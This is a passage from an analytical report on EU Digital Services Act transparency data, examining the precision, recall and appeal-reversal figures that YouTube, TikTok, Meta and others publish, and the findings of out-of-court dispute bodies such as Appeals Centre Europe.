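Snap, the company behind Snapchat, must therefore have used different items or different weights for the three measures, or made a mistake. On 1 April 2026, it also replaced its original report of 27 February with the *European Union DSA Transparency Report (Version 2.0)* (2026). Trujillo and colleagues do not specify which version they used, so it is unclear whether the revision changed the three figures.

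### Why YouTube's recall is close to zero

In a test set of one million items that fits YouTube's figures for user content, about 10,800 items would break the rules. The software would act on 19 of the million items, 16 of them correctly. A program that did nothing would be 98.92% accurate on the same set, which is the accuracy YouTube reported.

According to Google, automated systems first detect the vast majority of the content that YouTube reviews and acts on. They only sometimes remove or restrict a suspicious video themselves, and in many cases they send it to a moderator. In calculating recall, YouTube may have credited the software only with violations that it handled alone. If so, every video that software found and a person then removed would count as a miss, which would lower recall sharply even if detection worked well.

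This explanation fits Google's description, but it probably isn't sufficient. Trujillo and colleagues found that YouTube reported far more automation in its transparency report than in its database records. Suppose software alone handled just one million of the roughly 30 million measures YouTube took against user content on its own initiative. At the reported precision, about 860,000 of these would be correct. A recall of 0.0015 would then imply more than 570 million violations in six months, nearly all of them missed. That total is hard to believe, even though spam comments can reach very large numbers.

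YouTube may also have measured precision and recall on different samples. It almost certainly didn't use a single random sample, because at 19 automated actions per million items, reviewers would have had to judge more than five million items to find 100 such actions. YouTube could have checked its removals to calculate precision and searched material that was still online to calculate recall. Software would already have deleted many of the violations it could recognise, so the second sample would mostly contain violations it had missed. YouTube has long drawn a sample like the second one for its violative view rate.

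Both explanations are inferences, and both could be partly right. YouTube also entered ranges where the file on automated means required averages, so the single values in the table may leave out some variation. Either way, the 0.0015 figure is not good evidence that YouTube fails to find 99.85% of the rule-breaking material on its site.

### How many wrongful removals a small error rate allows

TikTok has published enough data to estimate roughly, from its precision, how many items its software wrongly removes. Software made 93.8% of its 112 million removals in the second half of 2025, or about 105 million. If 2.4% of those were wrong, it wrongly removed about 2.5 million items in the EU in six months, or nearly 14,000 a day. A change of 0.1 percentage points in precision would change the estimate by about 105,000 removals.

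In the first half of 2026, 94.1% of the 104 million removals were automated, or about 98 million. If precision stayed the same, about 2.35 million of these were wrong. The fall from 2.5 million would then reflect only the smaller number of removals.

These counts do not cover all of TikTok's moderation measures. TikTok reported taking 259 million measures on its own initiative in the second half of 2025, more than twice the number of removals. The others presumably include milder restrictions and actions against accounts, and their error rate could be higher or lower.

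TikTok's worldwide figures suggest that the rate for videos may be higher than 2.4%. In the last quarter of 2025, TikTok removed 175.3 million videos and reinstated 8.4 million, or 4.8%. That figure includes removals by human moderators and countries outside the EU, and reinstatements are an imperfect measure of mistakes, as Meta pointed out about its own. But if comments are easier to judge than videos, adding millions of them to the EU total would raise the reported precision without making video removals more accurate.

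The same arithmetic for recall gives about 6.8 million missed violations in the second half of 2025. This figure is unsuitable as an estimate of what TikTok left online, because the test set seems to have consisted almost entirely of violations, so those that nobody had noticed were probably never in it.

### Meta's two precision figures

Meta publishes a second measure, enforcement precision, which it defines as the percentage of removals that were correct. It introduced the measure worldwide in its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) and has since updated it in its *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026).

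| Measure | Facebook | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| DSA precision, second half of 2025 | 96% | 97% |
| Worldwide enforcement precision, third quarter of 2025 | Above 90% | Above 87% |
| Worldwide enforcement precision, end of the first half of 2026 | Around 91% | Around 92% |

About one in ten removals was wrong in the third quarter of 2025 by the worldwide measure. By the DSA measure, about one in 25 removals was wrong on Facebook and one in 33 on Instagram. Instagram's share of wrong removals is slightly lower than Facebook's in the DSA figures but was higher in the first worldwide figures.

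Meta also stated the worldwide result in a more favorable way, saying it had wrongly removed less than 0.1% of all content. Both statements can be true, because Meta removed less than 1% of what people posted and about a tenth of those removals were mistakes. But people produced hundreds of billions of posts and comments that quarter, and 0.1% of even 200 billion is 200 million. The actual number of mistaken removals may be much lower, since Meta gave only an upper limit.

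Several differences could explain the gap between the two measures. The DSA rows cover automated moderation, whereas enforcement precision also includes removals by human reviewers. Enforcement precision is also a worldwide measure, so it covers many languages and countries that the EU figures leave out. It counts only content, while the DSA figure may include closed accounts, as the old overturn rate appears to have done.

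Human reviewers' mistakes alone are unlikely to explain the gap between the 96% and 90% figures. In the first half of 2025, software made about 81% of Facebook's removals of ordinary posts in the EU. If that share also held worldwide and the software was right 96% of the time, human reviewers would have to be wrong in about 36% of their removals for only 90% of all removals to be correct. Reviewers do get the harder cases, but that error rate would be remarkably high for the people whose judgments Meta uses to train and check its classifiers.

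Different definitions of error could explain much of the gap. The DSA figure may still depend on restorations and so count only the mistakes that Meta undid, while enforcement precision may come from reviewers who re-examine a sample of removals and so also reflect mistakes that nobody contested. That would explain why the worldwide figure is lower on both platforms, but it is a guess, because Meta does not specify in its announcement who decides whether a removal was correct.

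Averages over months can also conceal short failures. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) described the company's rate of mistakes as consistent except for "a very brief period" in the last quarter of 2025, when a bug more than doubled the number of false positives. During that period, users' risk of losing a post by mistake was much higher than the quarterly figure suggests.

Instagram's improvement from above 87% to around 92% may be real, since Meta has been replacing older classifiers with large language models, which it says make fewer mistakes in its tests. But Meta's measurements can also change while the software stays the same. In the last quarter of 2025, the estimated share of Instagram views that were of nudity and sexual activity rose by roughly half, from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%. Meta attributed the apparent increase to changes in how it trained the reviewers who label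 its samples. If reviewers also supply the reference labels for enforcement precision, new instructions could raise or lower that figure by several points.

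## What appeals and reversals say about error

When a user appeals a moderation decision, the platform must review it and include the number of reversals in its transparency report. In February 2026, the European Commission reported that platforms had reversed almost 50 million decisions, or 30% of the 165 million that users had appealed since the DSA began to apply. The large social media platforms report that 86% to almost 100% of their software's actions are correct. These figures can both be true because users choose which decisions to appeal. If they appeal only a small share, a 30% reversal rate is compatible with almost any overall error rate.

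### From complaint to outcome

Suppose the person who wrote the deleted harassment comment was quoting abuse she had received, and she asks the platform for another review. According to Meta's *Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025), Facebook users can do this if Meta has removed a post, shown it to fewer people, blocked its earnings or closed an account. People who reported a post can also complain if Meta left it up. Users who lose may be able to appeal to the Oversight Board, a body Meta set up to review some of its decisions.

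Software alone may not decide complaints, but it can sort them, score the comment again and suggest an outcome. In the first half of 2025, Meta took a median of 0.9 hours to decide a complaint on Facebook or Instagram, compared with 9.2 hours to act on a notice of illegal content on Facebook. The short time does not prove that software made the decisions, because about 220 people working eight-hour shifts could read all of the roughly 52,000 complaints Facebook received each day, at two minutes each. But the median does not show how long anyone looked at a case, or whether the reviewer could see the first decision.

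Platforms also differ in how they record outcomes. Automattic, the company behind Tumblr and WordPress.com, counts an appeal as approved if it reversed or only altered the decision. For affected users, Automattic's *Appeals by Reporters* lists 3,488 approved appeals, 3,935 rejected ones and 865 duplicates. The success rate is 42% with the duplicates and 47% without them. In Meta's reports, a complaint decided in January may concern a post removed in November, so the complaints and removals in one report do not fully match.

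### How many complaints succeed

Maynard, in *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, added up the complaints in the very large platforms' reports for the second half of 2025. Platforms fully or partly reversed 17.7 million of 45.3 million decisions, or 39.1%.

| Service | Complaints | Reversed in full or in part |
|---|---|---|
| Google Search | 17.8 million | Not reported |
| TikTok | 15.4 million | 46.2% |
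| YouTube | 7.0 million | 9.6% |
| Google Shopping | 2.3 million | 90.3% |
| SHEIN | 514,510 | 93.5% |
| Amazon | 427,067 | 67.1% |
| Snapchat | 130,767 | 11.8% |

The 39.1% excludes Google Search because Google did not disclose the outcomes of its 17.8 million complaints. The overall rate would be 28% if Google rejected them all and 56% if it accepted them all. The Commission's 30% probably covers an earlier period, since the Commission announced it on 17 February 2026 and platforms had until the end of that month to publish these reports.

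Maynard links the differences between services to their business models, because shopping sites reverse the most, but that can't be the whole explanation. Facebook also has a marketplace, and in the first half of 2025 Meta restored only 8% of the listings whose removal sellers contested. Some shopping sites may restore a listing once the seller has corrected it or sent a missing document, and then record a reversal even though the removal was justified.

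Meta's 2025 report gives more detail on the type of restriction than these totals do. The percentages below are calculated from its Facebook counts for the first half of that year.

| Restriction | Number | Done by software | Share contested | Contested decisions reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary posts removed | 23.8 million | 81% | 9.5% | 35% |
| Accounts closed | 108.7 million | 97% | 3.5% | 23% |
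| Marketplace listings removed | 10.1 million | 52% | 1.4% | 8% |
| Posts demoted, seven categories | 1.2 million | 100% | 18% | 57% |
| Earnings blocked on a post | 0.9 million | 100% | 5.9% | 36% |

The combined reversal rate for posts and accounts is 27%, which doesn't match the rate for either. Most of the closed accounts fell under Meta's rules on account integrity. Many were presumably fake, and people who run fake accounts in bulk have little reason to contest each closure. The 23% reversal rate for accounts therefore comes from a small and unusual group of appeals, probably with a much larger share of real people than among all closed accounts.

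The last two rows are the only ones in the table where software made every decision. Users won more than half of their complaints about demotions, in categories such as nudity, drugs and graphic violence. But Meta demotes posts that may be problematic or low quality without finding that they broke a rule, so lifting a demotion is weaker evidence of error than restoring a deleted post.

Meta does not separate complaints about automated removals from complaints about removals by human moderators. It does break down both removals and complaints by rule, and the share of removals that are automated varies a lot between rules.

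| Rule | Removed by software | Removals contested | Complaints that succeeded | All removals reversed after a complaint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | 99% | 3.6% | 27% | 1.0% |
| Nudity and sexual activity | 94% | 14% | 55% | 7.6% |
| Cybersecurity | 91% | 2.6% | 94% | 2.5% |
| Hateful conduct | 49% | 21% | 12% | 2.5% |
| Bullying and harassment | 15% | 23% | 17% | 4.0% |
| Violence and incitement | 11% | 18% | 16% | 2.8% |

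Complaints succeeded more often where software did most of the moderation. Software may make more mistakes than people, or reviewers may be more willing to overrule a program than a colleague. The rules also differ, since two people can more easily agree on whether a photo shows a nipple than on whether a remark is bullying. The data in the table aren't enough to separate these explanations.

Ranking policy areas by the share of complaints that succeed would be misleading. Complaints about cybersecurity removals were more than five times as likely to succeed as complaints about bullying removals, yet Meta reversed a larger share of all bullying removals because far more people contested them.

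Only appeals from people who reported content provide evidence about missed violations. Facebook users filed 1.94 million of these appeals about ordinary posts that Meta had left up, and Meta then removed 190,252 posts, or about 10%. Meta had missed these violations even after someone reported them. The count excludes violations that nobody reported and those that were reported but not appealed, so it can't be used to calculate recall.

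### Why a reversal rate is not an error rate

Platforms have to report the precision of their moderation software, which they can measure on all of its removals, not only the ones users contest. At least in principle, that makes precision closer to a "self-graded error rate" than the reversal rate, which Maynard calls the "closest thing the DSA gives us" to one.

Let *N* be the number of restrictions, *A* the number that users appeal and *V* the number that the platform reverses. Assume, generously, that the platform decides every appeal correctly. Then *V* restrictions were wrong and *A* − *V* were right, but nobody has checked the other *N* − *A*. If all of those were right, the share of wrong decisions is as low as it can be, and if all of them were wrong, it is as high as it can be:

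lowest possible share = *V* / *N*

highest possible share = (*N* − *A* + *V*) / *N*

If a platform removes 1,000,000 comments, receives 50,000 appeals and reverses 15,000 of the removals, its reversal rate is 30%. At least those 15,000 removals, or 1.5% of the total, were wrong. If the 950,000 removals that nobody appealed were all wrong too, the total would be 965,000, or 96.5%. The gap between these limits always equals the share of removals that nobody appealed, here 95 percentage points.

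Real figures give equally wide ranges. Between 3.3% and 93.8% of the ordinary posts that Meta removed from Facebook in the first half of 2025 were removed wrongly, and between 0.8% and 97.3% of the accounts it closed were closed wrongly. For TikTok in the second half of 2025, the range is 2.8% to 96.8%, based on the 258.7 million own-initiative measures that Trujillo and colleagues found in its report. These limits are approximate because some complaints concern earlier decisions and TikTok's total may include complaints from people whose reports it rejected.

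The lower limit on TikTok's error rate is more useful than the implausible figure of 96.8%. TikTok reversed about 7.1 million decisions in that half-year, whereas its reported precision implies only about 2.5 million wrongful removals by software. Even if users had contested every one of those removals, at least 4.6 million reversals would have to concern something else, such as milder restrictions, closed accounts, decisions by human moderators or decisions from earlier months. That is possible, since removals made up less than half of TikTok's measures. If these other decisions don't account for the difference, TikTok's reported precision is too high.

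Who appeals matters as much as how many people do. Someone who has posted an innocent joke is more likely to contest its removal than a spammer who expected to be caught. Suppose that 2% of 1,000,000 removals are wrong, and that users appeal 40% of the wrong ones but only 2% of the right ones. If the platform decides every appeal correctly, 29% succeed, although only 2% of the removals were mistakes. A much worse classifier can produce exactly the same published numbers:

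| | Better classifier | Worse classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong removals | 20,000 (2%) | 100,000 (10%) |
| Appeals against wrong removals | 8,000 (40% of them) | 8,000 (8% of them) |
| Right removals | 980,000 | 900,000 |
| Appeals against right removals | 19,600 (2% of them) | 19,600 (about 2.2% of them) |
| All appeals | 27,600 | 27,600 |
| Reversal rate | 29% | 29% |

In symbols, with *w* for the share of removals that are wrong, *a* for the share of wrong removals that users appeal and *c* for the share of right ones:

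reversal rate = *w* × *a* / (*w* × *a* + (1 − *w*) × *c*)

Platforms publish enough to calculate the left side of this equation but not *w*, *a* or *c*, which also makes changes over time hard to interpret. If the better platform makes its appeal button more prominent and users start to contest 4% of correct removals instead of 2%, its reversal rate drops from 29% to 17% even though its classifier has not improved.

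### Who doesn't appeal

Meta's tables show that appeal rates vary widely. Users contested 23% of removals for bullying but only 1.4% of removed marketplace listings. The tables don't describe the people who appeal. Sellers can often repost a listing, which is quicker than appealing, while people accused of bullying may want to clear their names. Most appeals against bullying removals failed.

Under Article 23 of the DSA, a platform can suspend the handling of complaints from users who often file manifestly unfounded ones. According to Maynard, the very large platforms reported 1.65 million such suspensions in the second half of 2025. YouTube made 1.52 million of them, about one for every five complaints it received.

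This could help explain why YouTube reverses so few decisions. If spammers contest removals in bulk, their failed complaints lower the reversal rate even if ordinary users win most of their cases. But YouTube itself decides which complaints are manifestly unfounded. If it applies the label too freely, it also shuts out people with good cases, and the statistics don't include their later complaints.

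Platforms can also discover mistakes without a complaint. In Meta's breakdown of its automation overturn rate by language, the lowest rate for ordinary Facebook posts was 5.9%. At that rate, Meta would have restored 1.1 million of the 19.3 million posts that software removed, but it restored only 786,000 after complaints. The comparison is rough, because the language figures may include demotions and leave out posts with no identifiable language. Still, it suggests that Meta restored several hundred thousand posts on its own, perhaps after finding a faulty entry in its list of banned images. A count of successful complaints leaves out those mistakes, so the lower limit of 3.3% may be too low.

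### When the second decision is wrong

All these calculations assume that the platform decides every appeal correctly, but a reviewer who can see the first decision may defer to it. If reviewers at the better platform wrongly upheld a quarter of the mistaken removals that reached them, reversals would fall from 8,000 to 6,000 and the reversal rate from 29% to 22%. The platform's removals would then look more accurate only because its reviewers had failed to correct some of the mistakes.

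Software can have the same effect. If the platform runs the harassment classifier on the comment again, the score will again be 0.93. A newer model may give a different score, but if it was trained on the same reviewers' labels, it is likely to repeat some of the old model's errors. Transparency reports give the number of reversals but not how often the reviewer confirmed what software had suggested. Auditors have found fault with complaint handling more generally. The accounting firm KPMG compared the yearly audits that the DSA requires and listed Article 20, on internal complaints, among the duties that drew the most negative opinions.

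The reversal rate can also overstate how often classifiers make mistakes. A platform may restore a post because giving in is easier than arguing with the user, particularly if the user is an advertiser. It may also have changed its rules between the removal and the review. If the reviewer applies the new rule, the platform records a reversal even though the classifier applied the old one correctly.

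Reviewers lower a platform's reversal rate when they wrongly uphold removals and raise it when they wrongly undo them, so a moderate rate could come from accurate reviewers or from reviewers who make both kinds of error. In the second case, either of the limits calculated above could be wrong.

### The case about Meta's complaint system

In October 2025, the European Commission preliminarily found that Facebook and Instagram did not let users challenge moderation decisions effectively (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations*, 2025). Users could not explain why they were appealing or supply evidence, according to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation* (2026). Until now, the woman whose comment was deleted could not have told Meta in an appeal that she was quoting someone else's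 abuse.

A reviewer in this system has little more information than the classifier had. This seriously limits reviews of cases that depend on context, such as quotation, irony or reclaimed slurs, and the problem is worse for accounts. The owner of a blocked Facebook page, for example, could not attach a document to prove ownership. According to heise online's *EU Commission Accuses Meta of Insufficient Complaint Reporting Systems*, Commission officials said that blocked pages were especially hard to appeal and that they had received "hundreds of complaints" about Meta's platforms.

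On 30 November 2026, the European Commission made the changes Meta had offered legally binding and gave the company four months to carry them out, according to *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*. Users will get a text box to explain their complaint and will be able to attach up to three files. Meta must also make illegal content easier to report, which should take two clicks instead of 11 to 20.

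The Commission closed this part of its investigation without ruling that Meta complies with the DSA, as it confirmed to Ströbele Romero (2026) for *Meta bessert oberflächlich nach* ("Meta makes superficial improvements"), an article on the German news site netzpolitik.org. She doubts that a text box and an attachment will be enough for people who have lost their accounts, because Meta may be using automation to handle complaints as well as to moderate. Martha Dimitratou, who runs Repro Uncensored, told her the organisation had documented more than 700 cases across Europe in 2026, over 360 of them in the EU. Dimitratou wants fixed deadlines for lifting wrongful suspensions, and an explanation from Meta of who will examine the new evidence and what part software will play.

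Her figures come from people who sought out a campaign group, so they can't show how common wrongful suspensions are. In the first half of 2025, Meta restored 861,537 Facebook accounts after complaints. But she is right to ask who reads the evidence, because the new form will change very little if software handles most complaints without processing what people write in the text box.

If the commitments work, Meta's reversal rate will become harder to compare with earlier years. Reviewers who read an explanation should recognise more mistakes, which would raise the rate, but a more inviting form may also attract weaker complaints and lower it. Easier reporting will probably lead to more rejected reports, and so to more complaints from the people who made them. Those complaints rarely succeed on Facebook. Meta has until the end of March 2027 to make the changes, so its report for the first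 half of that year may combine complaints from the old and new systems.

### What a random sample would add

Appeals data don't show how many unappealed decisions were wrong, but a platform could estimate this cheaply by reviewing a random sample. In the earlier example of a million removals, 50,000 appeals and 15,000 reversals, the platform would draw 1,000 removals at random from the 950,000 that nobody contested and have trained reviewers judge them without seeing the first decision. If the reviewers found 10 mistakes, or 1%, that would suggest about 9,500 mistakes among all the uncontested removals. Adding the 15,000 reversals gives about 24,500 wrong removals, or 2.5% of the million.

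With a sample of that size, the 95% confidence interval for the error rate is about 2.0% to 3.2%. Without the sample, the possible range was 1.5% to 96.5%. The platform has already paid for 50,000 appeal reviews, so another 1,000 would increase the number of reviews by 2%.

The reviewers could also judge a few hundred decided appeals without knowing the outcomes. If they often disagreed with removals that the platform had upheld, the appeal process would be letting mistakes stand. The platform could draw separate samples for each classifier and for accounts, where a mistake harms the user most. These checks would not reveal missed violations, and the platform's own reviewers would still decide what counts as a mistake.

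Meta's worldwide enforcement precision, most recently around 91% for Facebook, may come from samples of this kind. If 9% of the 23.8 million posts that Meta removed from Facebook in the EU in the first half of 2025 were wrongly removed, that would be about 2.1 million posts. Meta restored 786,000 posts after complaints, which would be about 37% of the wrong removals. Users would then have contested that 37% and about 7% of the correct removals.

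These numbers combine a worldwide figure with European complaints from a year earlier, and they rest on the assumption that Meta decided every complaint correctly. They are fairly close to the invented appeal rates of 40% and 2%. If they are even roughly right, most people whose posts Meta wrongly removed never got them back through a complaint.

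## What independent dispute bodies find

Platforms decide complaints about their own moderation, so a successful complaint shows only that a company reversed its decision. Out-of-court dispute bodies provide an outside judgment. Between October 2025 and September 2026, Appeals Centre Europe, a non-profit body in Dublin, disagreed with platforms in 74% of the cases in which it could review the disputed content. In the second half of 2025, very large platforms reversed about 39% of the decisions that users contested with them directly. However, the two rates cover very different cases. Most of the evidence in the Appeals Centre's second report concerns posts that platforms left online, and the Centre made most of the decisions in that report without seeing the disputed content.

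### From dispute to decision

National regulators certify dispute bodies that meet the DSA's standards of independence and expertise. Sullivan, Shipp and Badiei counted eleven in September 2026 (*The Overlooked Issue Undercutting EU’s Out-of-Court Dispute System*, 2026). The bodies choose which languages and subjects they cover, and they don't all apply the same standard. The Appeals Centre interprets a platform's rules with reference to human rights and checks whether the platform followed them. Impress Dispute Resolutions (2026), a newer Irish body, decides complaints about illegal content. The two could reach opposite conclusions about the same post without either making a mistake.

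The woman who quoted the abuse she had received could take her deleted comment to Appeals Centre Europe. According to its *Transparency Report* (2026), she would fill in a form free of charge, and staff would check whether they could take the case. They turn away, for example, disputes about hacked accounts, impersonation and copyright, and removals more than six months old. If they accept the case, they ask the platform for the comment. If the platform provides it, reviewers decide whether the removal followed the platform's rules.

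If the platform does not send the disputed post within 30 days, the Appeals Centre may issue a default decision in the user's favor. If the post is still online, staff can instead view it through the link the user supplied. The platform must engage in good faith but does not have to follow the decision. In the year to March 2026, decisions took an average of 65 days.

### Decisions made without seeing the content

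Appeals Centre Europe has published three reports. The figures for the latest come from its *Transparency Report Reveals Extent of Scams on Social Media* (2026) and EconoTimes' *EU Appeals Center Finds Rule Breaches in 86% of 1,000+ Scam Cases* (2026).

| | Nov 2024 – Aug 2025 | Apr 2025 – Mar 2026 | Oct 2025 – Sep 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disputes received | 9,822 | More than 24,000 | 43,000 |
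| Eligible disputes | 3,337 | About 12,400 | More than 19,600 |
| Decisions after seeing the content | About 750 | 2,907 | Nearly 5,000 |
| Platform overturned in those decisions | About 52% | 59% | 74% |

Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2025) gives a headline overturn rate of 77% across 1,565 decisions, higher than the 52% in the table. The headline rate includes default decisions, which were made without reviewers seeing the content and accounted for 52% of all decisions. Reviewers saw the content and disagreed with the platform in only 25% of all decisions, and they saw it and agreed in 23%.

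Counting defaults as overturned decisions can change which platform looks worst. The last column below is calculated from the shares in that first report.

| Platform | Default decisions | Overturned, counting defaults | Overturned after seeing the content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 45% | 76% | 56% |
| Instagram | 77% | 87% | 43% |
| TikTok | 57% | 69% | 28% |
| YouTube | 45% | 72% | 50% |

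Instagram has the highest rate, 87%, when default decisions are included, but reviewers who saw its content mostly agreed with Meta's decisions. The 87% therefore reflects Meta's failure to find or send Instagram posts more than how it judged them. YouTube's figures are based on only 29 decisions.

The second report has 7,378 default decisions, 72% of the total. Including them would raise the overturn rate from 59% to 88%. Reviewers saw the content in fewer than 150 account suspension cases and overturned about 35% of those suspensions. Including the roughly 5,000 suspension cases decided by default would raise that rate to about 98%.

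A default decision doesn't show whether the platform's original decision was right. By the Appeals Centre's standard, the share of decisions in the second report that were real errors could range from 17%, if the platforms were right in every default case, to 88%, if they were wrong in all of them. The Appeals Centre now leads with the rate for content it has seen, which is the better choice.

### Why the rate rose to 74%

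The second and third reports both cover October 2025 to March 2026, so the most recent decisions probably differ from earlier ones by more than the increase from 59% to 74%.

Scams may account for only about three of the 15 percentage points, even though they were the largest group of eligible disputes from April to September 2026. Irish Legal News' *Appeals Centre Report shows social media platforms failing to remove fraud* (2026) gives a rate of 86% for more than 1,000 cases in which platforms had left reported scams online. If 1,000 of 5,000 reviewed cases were scams, the rate for the other 4,000 would still be about 71%.

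At the second report's rates, the rate for the remaining cases could reach 71% only if nearly all of them concerned hate speech or violent content that platforms had left up. So either the mix of cases changed drastically, or the Appeals Centre disagreed with platforms more often about the same kind of case. Platforms may have become worse at moderation, users and campaign groups may have learned which cases succeed, and the Appeals Centre, which recently more than doubled its Dublin review team, may have become stricter.

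TikTok's figures show that such rates are unstable. In the first report, the Appeals Centre overturned 28% of the TikTok decisions it could review. In the second, it overturned roughly 61% of those about posts and comments. TikTok's moderation is unlikely to have deteriorated that much within a year.

### Wrong removals and violations left online

An overturned removal suggests a false positive, while an overturned decision to leave a post up suggests a missed violation. The classifier may not be solely responsible for the miss, because someone had already reported the post and the platform had refused to act. In the second report, about three quarters of the decisions made after seeing the content were of the latter kind.

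| Platform | Removals judged wrong | Reported posts wrongly left up | Of these, reported as hate speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 187 of 341 (55%) | 329 of 599 (55%) | 235 of 385 (61%) |
| Instagram | 78 of 167 (47%) | 547 of 770 (71%) | 418 of 565 (74%) |
| TikTok | 41 of 83 (49%) | 353 of 564 (63%) | 242 of 291 (83%) |
| YouTube | – | 121 of 227 (53%) | 111 of 192 (58%) |

Hate speech dominates the figures for posts left up. For TikTok, the rate is 83% for hate speech and about 41% for everything else.

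Three campaign groups (digiQ in Slovakia, the "NEVER AGAIN" Association in Poland and Media Diversity Institute Global in Belgium) submitted more than 1,000 of the reviewed cases, or nearly half of those about posts left up. The Appeals Centre sided with the three groups 68% of the time, and with digiQ 84% of the time. These groups know the rules and select posts they think break them. If digiQ concentrated on one platform, that alone could raise the platform's rate well above the others'.

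Cases can also come in clusters. After a Champions League match between Liverpool and Galatasaray in March 2026, the non-profit Vigilia Tech submitted hundreds of disputes about racist posts on Instagram. The Appeals Centre found a violation in all 20 it had reviewed by the time of its report. Many of the disputed comments compared Black players to monkeys, so the 20 cases may show one repeated failure rather than 20 separate ones.

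The breakdown by rule is more useful for finding faults, because it includes both kinds of mistake:

| Rule | Removals judged wrong | Reported posts wrongly left up |
|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 35 of 77 (45%) | 1,006 of 1,433 (70%) |
| Nudity and sexual activity | 111 of 229 (48%) | 11 of 18 (61%) |
| Restricted goods and services | 65 of 100 (65%) | 0 of 19 |
| Violence and crime | 12 of 20 (60%) | 138 of 183 (75%) |
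| Fraud and scams | 19 of 33 (58%) | 36 of 45 (80%) |
| Harassment and bullying | 17 of 40 (43%) | 29 of 79 (37%) |
| Misinformation | 0 of 12 | 96 of 310 (31%) |

For restricted goods, such as medicines and drugs, every mistake the Appeals Centre found was a wrongful removal. Nineteen cases are too few to rule out missed violations, but overly strict enforcement is the first thing to check. For scams, platforms both removed legitimate content and left up violations, so a lower threshold for removal would catch more fraud but probably also remove more legitimate offers.

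The scams in the third report include an AI-generated woman on TikTok who says she wants a committed relationship, and a Facebook deepfake of a Moldovan economist promising a 2,000% return. A YouTube video about cryptocurrency urged viewers to copy code that probably gave the scammer access to their accounts. BEUC, a federation of consumer groups that supplied evidence for the European Commission's investigation of Meta, reports in *Meta fails to effectively tackle scams as EU Commission confirms consumer concerns* that the Commission has preliminarily found that Meta failed to reduce the risk of scams on Facebook and Instagram.

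### What platforms do not send

Between October 2025 and September 2026, the Appeals Centre asked Google for more than 850 pieces of content and received two. Reviewers can follow a link to a YouTube video that is still online, but unless Google sends them a deleted video, they can't judge whether removing it was a mistake. The table by platform therefore has a YouTube figure for posts left up but none for removals.

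Google's position has changed only slightly. It sent the Appeals Centre nothing during the period of the first report, when the Centre decided 29 of 343 eligible YouTube disputes. Columbia Gorge News (2025) quoted a YouTube spokesperson as saying that the Centre lacked "the privacy safeguards necessary for us to share the user data". The two sides have since reached a data-sharing agreement, but YouTube still maintains that the DSA's dispute rules do not cover comments.

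The Appeals Centre also rarely receives the posts that led to account suspensions. By March 2026, users had sent it more than 14,000 requests to review suspensions, of which over 5,000 were eligible. It asks platforms for the last post that supposedly broke the rules, but Meta supplied it in fewer than 100 of more than 4,600 eligible cases. Platforms sometimes said they could not find the post, and sometimes sent only the user's profile text. In its latest announcement, the Appeals Centre noted some improvement at Meta.

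The cases that reach reviewers may not be typical. A platform is more likely to find the offending post if its records are in order, and it may have less reason to look for one that would embarrass it. The 35% overturn rate for suspensions could therefore be too low, but fewer than 150 cases are too few to tell.

Much of the dispute about accounts is over what the DSA covers. Article 20 lets users challenge decisions that the "information" they provided is illegal or against the platform's terms, and Article 21 refers back to Article 20. Platforms say they close many accounts because of users' behavior, and argue that neither article covers those closures. The ODS Network's *Best Practices for a functioning, user-friendly and sustainable ODS Sector* (2026), a joint paper by ten certified bodies, accepts this argument for accounts that spread malware or log in from blocked devices, and for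 networks of fake accounts that platforms detect without looking at any content.

But the bodies object when platforms apply the same "behavior" label to users suspended for several forbidden posts, or to users who impersonate someone through a name and a photo. Their argument about repeated violations is strong, because each strike still depended on a judgment about a post. They also quote refusals that include neither the post nor the specific rule, which makes it impossible to tell whether those refusals were justified.

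This disagreement matters for the study of automated moderation because software closes nearly all the Facebook accounts that Meta shuts down, mostly under its account integrity rules. One of the refusals quoted by the dispute bodies cites "account integrity and authenticity". If Meta's reading prevails, the dispute bodies will provide little evidence about its largest category of automated decisions.

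### User Rights and the smaller bodies

User Rights, a Berlin body that specialises in social media, has a similar problem with missing evidence. *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement* (Eder, Russo and colleagues, 2026), written by staff of User Rights and the consultancy Tremau, compares User Rights' 2025 results with those of four other bodies. User Rights received 8,749 cases and rejected 4,281 as inadmissible, about half of those because they fell outside Article 21.

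It found the platform's decision unjustified in 84.4% of the proceedings it completed. The rate was 72.1% for cases with a substantive legal review, close to the Appeals Centre's latest figure. The two bodies have different users and methods, so the similarity may be a coincidence, but both disagree with platforms most of the time.

In cases where User Rights expected the platform to supply the restricted content, it made 66% of its decisions without the necessary information, and almost all of those went in the user's favor. Platforms can also reverse a restriction before the dispute body decides. These early reversals made up 35.8% of completed cases at User Rights, ranging from about 2% at one platform to more than half at another. As with internal complaints, a platform that reverses a restriction is not necessarily admitting an error.

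The smaller bodies also had difficulties. The Central European Appeals Hub in Slovakia completed 165 proceedings and found that some platforms sent only brief, standardised replies. Austria's RTR-GmbH said that a complicated registration process at platforms hindered cooperation in about 44% of admissible cases. The Hungarian body rejected cases about accounts that platforms had suspended after a hack, because it could not identify a separate decision to challenge.

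Platforms differ widely in what they do with dispute bodies' decisions. The outcome matched User Rights' conclusion in almost 90% of cases at TikTok but only about 13% at Meta's platforms. The Appeals Centre sent platforms more than 1,000 decisions on the three campaign groups' cases and knew of only a handful that they had carried out. When Meta rejects a decision, it and the dispute body have reached opposite conclusions about the same case, and no court has chosen between them. A classifier would then score worse against the dispute body's conclusion than against Meta's.

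### Fees and the Commission's study

Platforms question the bodies' incentives as well as their reading of the law. MLex's *Online platforms warn EU content-dispute system at risk of abuse, needs clarity* (2025) reports that Google, Meta and TikTok warned of inconsistency, abuse and rising costs through the Digital Trust & Safety Partnership, an initiative of technology companies. The Partnership also runs the working group behind Sullivan and colleagues' criticism of the fees.

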